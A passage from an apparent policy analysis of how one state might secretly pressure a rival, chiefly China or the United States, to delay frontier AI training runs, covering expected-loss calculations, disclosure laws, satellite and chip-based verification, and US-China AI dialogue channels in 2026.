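An open halt would mean a loss of 20 + 40 = 60 for him. He would agree to it only if the threat's credibility were above 0.60, so he refuses. A delay with a 30 percent chance of exposure has an expected loss of 20 + 0.3 × (40 + 20) = 38. He agrees to the delay because the threat's credibility is above 0.38.

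The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Concession | Loss from complying | Loss from refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open halt | 60 | 50 | Refuses |
| Delay, 30 percent chance of exposure | 38 | 50 | Agrees |
| Delay, 60 percent chance of exposure | 56 | 50 | Refuses |
| Delay worth 35 to the target | 53 | 50 | Refuses |
| Delay, with a 20 percent chance of punishment anyway | 58 | 50 | Refuses |
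| Open halt, public threat with credibility of 0.7 | 60 | 70 | Agrees |

The fifth row is probably the most important for China, whose commentators expect more American restrictions whatever it does. In that row, the target refuses the quiet delay if it sees more than a 12 percent chance of being punished after complying. A coercer could therefore keep the secret perfectly and still fail because the target doesn't believe its promise not to punish it later.

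A 30 percent chance of exposure is easy to reach. At the earlier rate of 1 percent for each person who knows, it takes only 36 people. If the chance is instead 5 percent a month, the cumulative chance reaches 30 percent after seven months and passes 50 percent, the most this target would accept, in the fourteenth. Secrecy therefore suits a delay of a few months much better than a lasting limit. AI advances quickly enough that a short delay might be useful, but for the same reason the coercer would soon have to demand another.

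### Who would notice

Engineers would be the first to notice a delay, because they know when a run should start, and many of them have friends at competing companies whom they might tell. Managers could give them other work and use the chips to answer customers' questions, which would earn money and avoid the suspicion that an idle data centre might raise. The engineers might still wonder why an urgent project had suddenly been put off for months.

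Outsiders would notice a long cap on computing power because the developer would spend less. A developer orders chips and electricity well in advance, so its suppliers would see the orders shrink. Investors would ask why a company that had raised billions to build models was no longer spending the money. Local politicians who had granted tax breaks for a data centre would ask what had happened to the jobs. Members of Congress could call executives to testify, while China's legislature is far less likely to embarrass its government in this way.

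Securities law makes some cover stories risky. A company listed in the United States has no general duty to announce every important development immediately, but its regular reports must discuss trends likely to affect its results, and it must not mislead investors. If executives blamed a technical fault when the real reason was a government request, shareholders who lost money could sue, so silence would be safer than a false explanation. A company preparing to sell shares for the first time would find it harder to stay silent, because it has to describe its main risks in a prospectus.

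How much this matters depends on the company. A delayed model might be a minor matter for Alphabet, which owns Google and earns most of its money from advertising, but a serious one for a company that sells little except AI. Chinese companies can face the same problem. Alibaba and Tencent, which both develop large models, are listed in Hong Kong, where companies must publish price-sensitive news as soon as reasonably practicable, with exceptions for some confidential matters.

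Laws on AI safety reveal less about a pause. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so these reports don't cover a model that stays in the laboratory. European law applies earlier, because a developer that intends to sell a very large model in the European Union has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its training will pass a set amount of computation. If the training then never happened, Commission officials might ask why.

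The punishment could be harder to hide than the concession. A company listed in the United States normally has four business days to report a cyberattack once it decides that the attack matters to investors. The attorney general can delay the report if publishing it would endanger national security or public safety. Without such a delay, if a president refused a secret demand and the coercer sabotaged a listed company in response, the attack could soon become public and the president would face pressure to retaliate.

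### What outsiders can check

Foreign intelligence agencies can see a large data centre from space and estimate its size from its cooling equipment and power supply. They can also track chip shipments, but they can't see what the chips are doing. A data centre that has stopped training a model and started serving customers may use about as much electricity as before, so a real delay and a fake one could look the same from above.

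AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that even an accurate count of chips would be a poor guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials by releasing a model built with far less money and equipment than its American competitors' models. Better methods can replace some of the missing chips, and researchers can develop them in small experiments that satellites would not detect. The programme might therefore continue to make much of its progress during a pause in large training runs.

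The same article warns that a government might deliberately understate its progress to avoid sabotage. A secret demand would give it another reason to do so. It could tell the coercer that it had delayed a training run, but move the work to another data centre or split it among several. It could collect a reward for delaying a run that was late anyway. It could also stop training new models but keep improving an old one. MIRI notes that developers can considerably improve a model's abilities after its main training, in ways they don't fully foresee.

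With the numbers used above, the target prefers a real delay to a fake one only if the coercer has at least a 40 percent chance of detecting a fake. Spies inside the project might give the coercer that chance, but satellite images alone probably wouldn't.

Researchers have proposed ways to check more. A chip can reply to signals from computers at known locations, and the time its reply takes shows the farthest away it could be. This would help the coercer find chips that had moved, but not learn what they were computing. To let an inspector check the computation, a developer could save sealed records of a model at intervals during training. The inspector would later choose one interval, repeat the computation on a trusted machine and compare the results. A false record should fail to match. The inspector would still have to know that no other chips were running an undeclared model.

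The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are pessimistic about limits on AI itself. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see a state's economic and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting. Such a system would examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer had broken the agreed limit. They call this speculative, though Hendrycks and Khoja describe later work on verification as early but promising.

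All these methods except spying need the target's cooperation, and most need equipment or visitors inside its data centres. Kennedy had the same problem at Dimona, where the visits were discreet but Israel could stage-manage them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a regime based on threatened sabotage needs AI projects to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but open enough for rival states to watch. A target state that improved its security against those groups would also make its promises harder for a rival to verify.

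### Could the American and Chinese channels carry a demand?

By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments had more ways to talk about AI than a year earlier, but none designed for threats. During Trump's visit to China in May, he and Xi agreed to a government dialogue on AI. Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson then described the two countries as leading AI powers that needed to work together. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, a Reuters report by Chen (2026), describes the talks planned for September as the first official ones in Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

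On September 20 Bessent, who leads the American side, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). However, *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to set up the incident channel and hold another high-level exchange by November.

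In the middle of that month, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A hotline that lets each government warn the other about accidents with its own models would be a poor channel for an ultimatum, because officials who received threats through it might stop trusting the warnings. The wider dialogue would be more useful, because an envoy at a regular meeting could ask for a private talk without reporters wondering why he had come. Bessent's role also brings in someone who can discuss trade, although better access to chips, the most obvious thing Washington could offer China, has so far not been part of the talks.

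Technical detail would make a demand about AI harder to deliver secretly. A demand to delay a training run has to specify which run, how large and for how long. A political envoy might garble these details, and sending enough engineers to get them right would let more people in on the secret. At US-China talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes a similar point about cooperation, arguing that support from national leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds.

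Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, observes that China has not publicly stated clear aims for the dialogue and has let the United States shape much of it. Outsiders might therefore see any unusual Chinese pause after a meeting as an American success, even if nothing leaked.

### The case for asking in public

A coercer that secretly demands limits on AI gives up allied help it may need. The machines that make the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. Washington can press China harder if its allies cooperate, but they are unlikely to accept losses for a demand they haven't heard about. They might also suspect a private bargain at their expense.

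People inside the target country may want the same limits as the coercer. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged Washington to discuss the speed of AI development with Beijing in the September dialogue, partly to preserve human control over the technology. Groups that agree could defend an American president who slowed down, but only if they knew about the proposal. Their support would make slowing down less humiliating for him. That support might disappear if opponents could accuse the groups of helping a foreign government carry out a threat, so a public proposal would serve them better than a public ultimatum.

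Publicity also makes it easier to check whether a company is keeping to a pause. Employees who see their company break a public pause know that the breach is important, and inspectors can visit without a cover story.

The best reason to go public is that both countries could accept the same limit. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and they could also pledge to restrict their largest training runs. Each leader could tell his citizens that he had restrained the other country. Each side also gives up less under a shared limit, because neither falls behind. If the shared limit reduces the value of what the target gives up from 20 to 10, and the humiliation from 40 to 15, the target's leader loses only 25 from an open agreement, less than the 38 he expected to lose from the secret delay.

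This would require the coercer to slow down too, and a government that believes it is winning may not want to. Companies with billions at stake would have time to organise against the agreement. A leader who had publicly sworn never to accept limits would find it hard to change his mind, so the proposal would have to come before either leader had made such a vow.

The two governments could combine the approaches by agreeing on a shared limit in private and then announcing it together. The target's leader would then have to hide only the threat that led to the agreement, which is much easier than hiding a halted training run.
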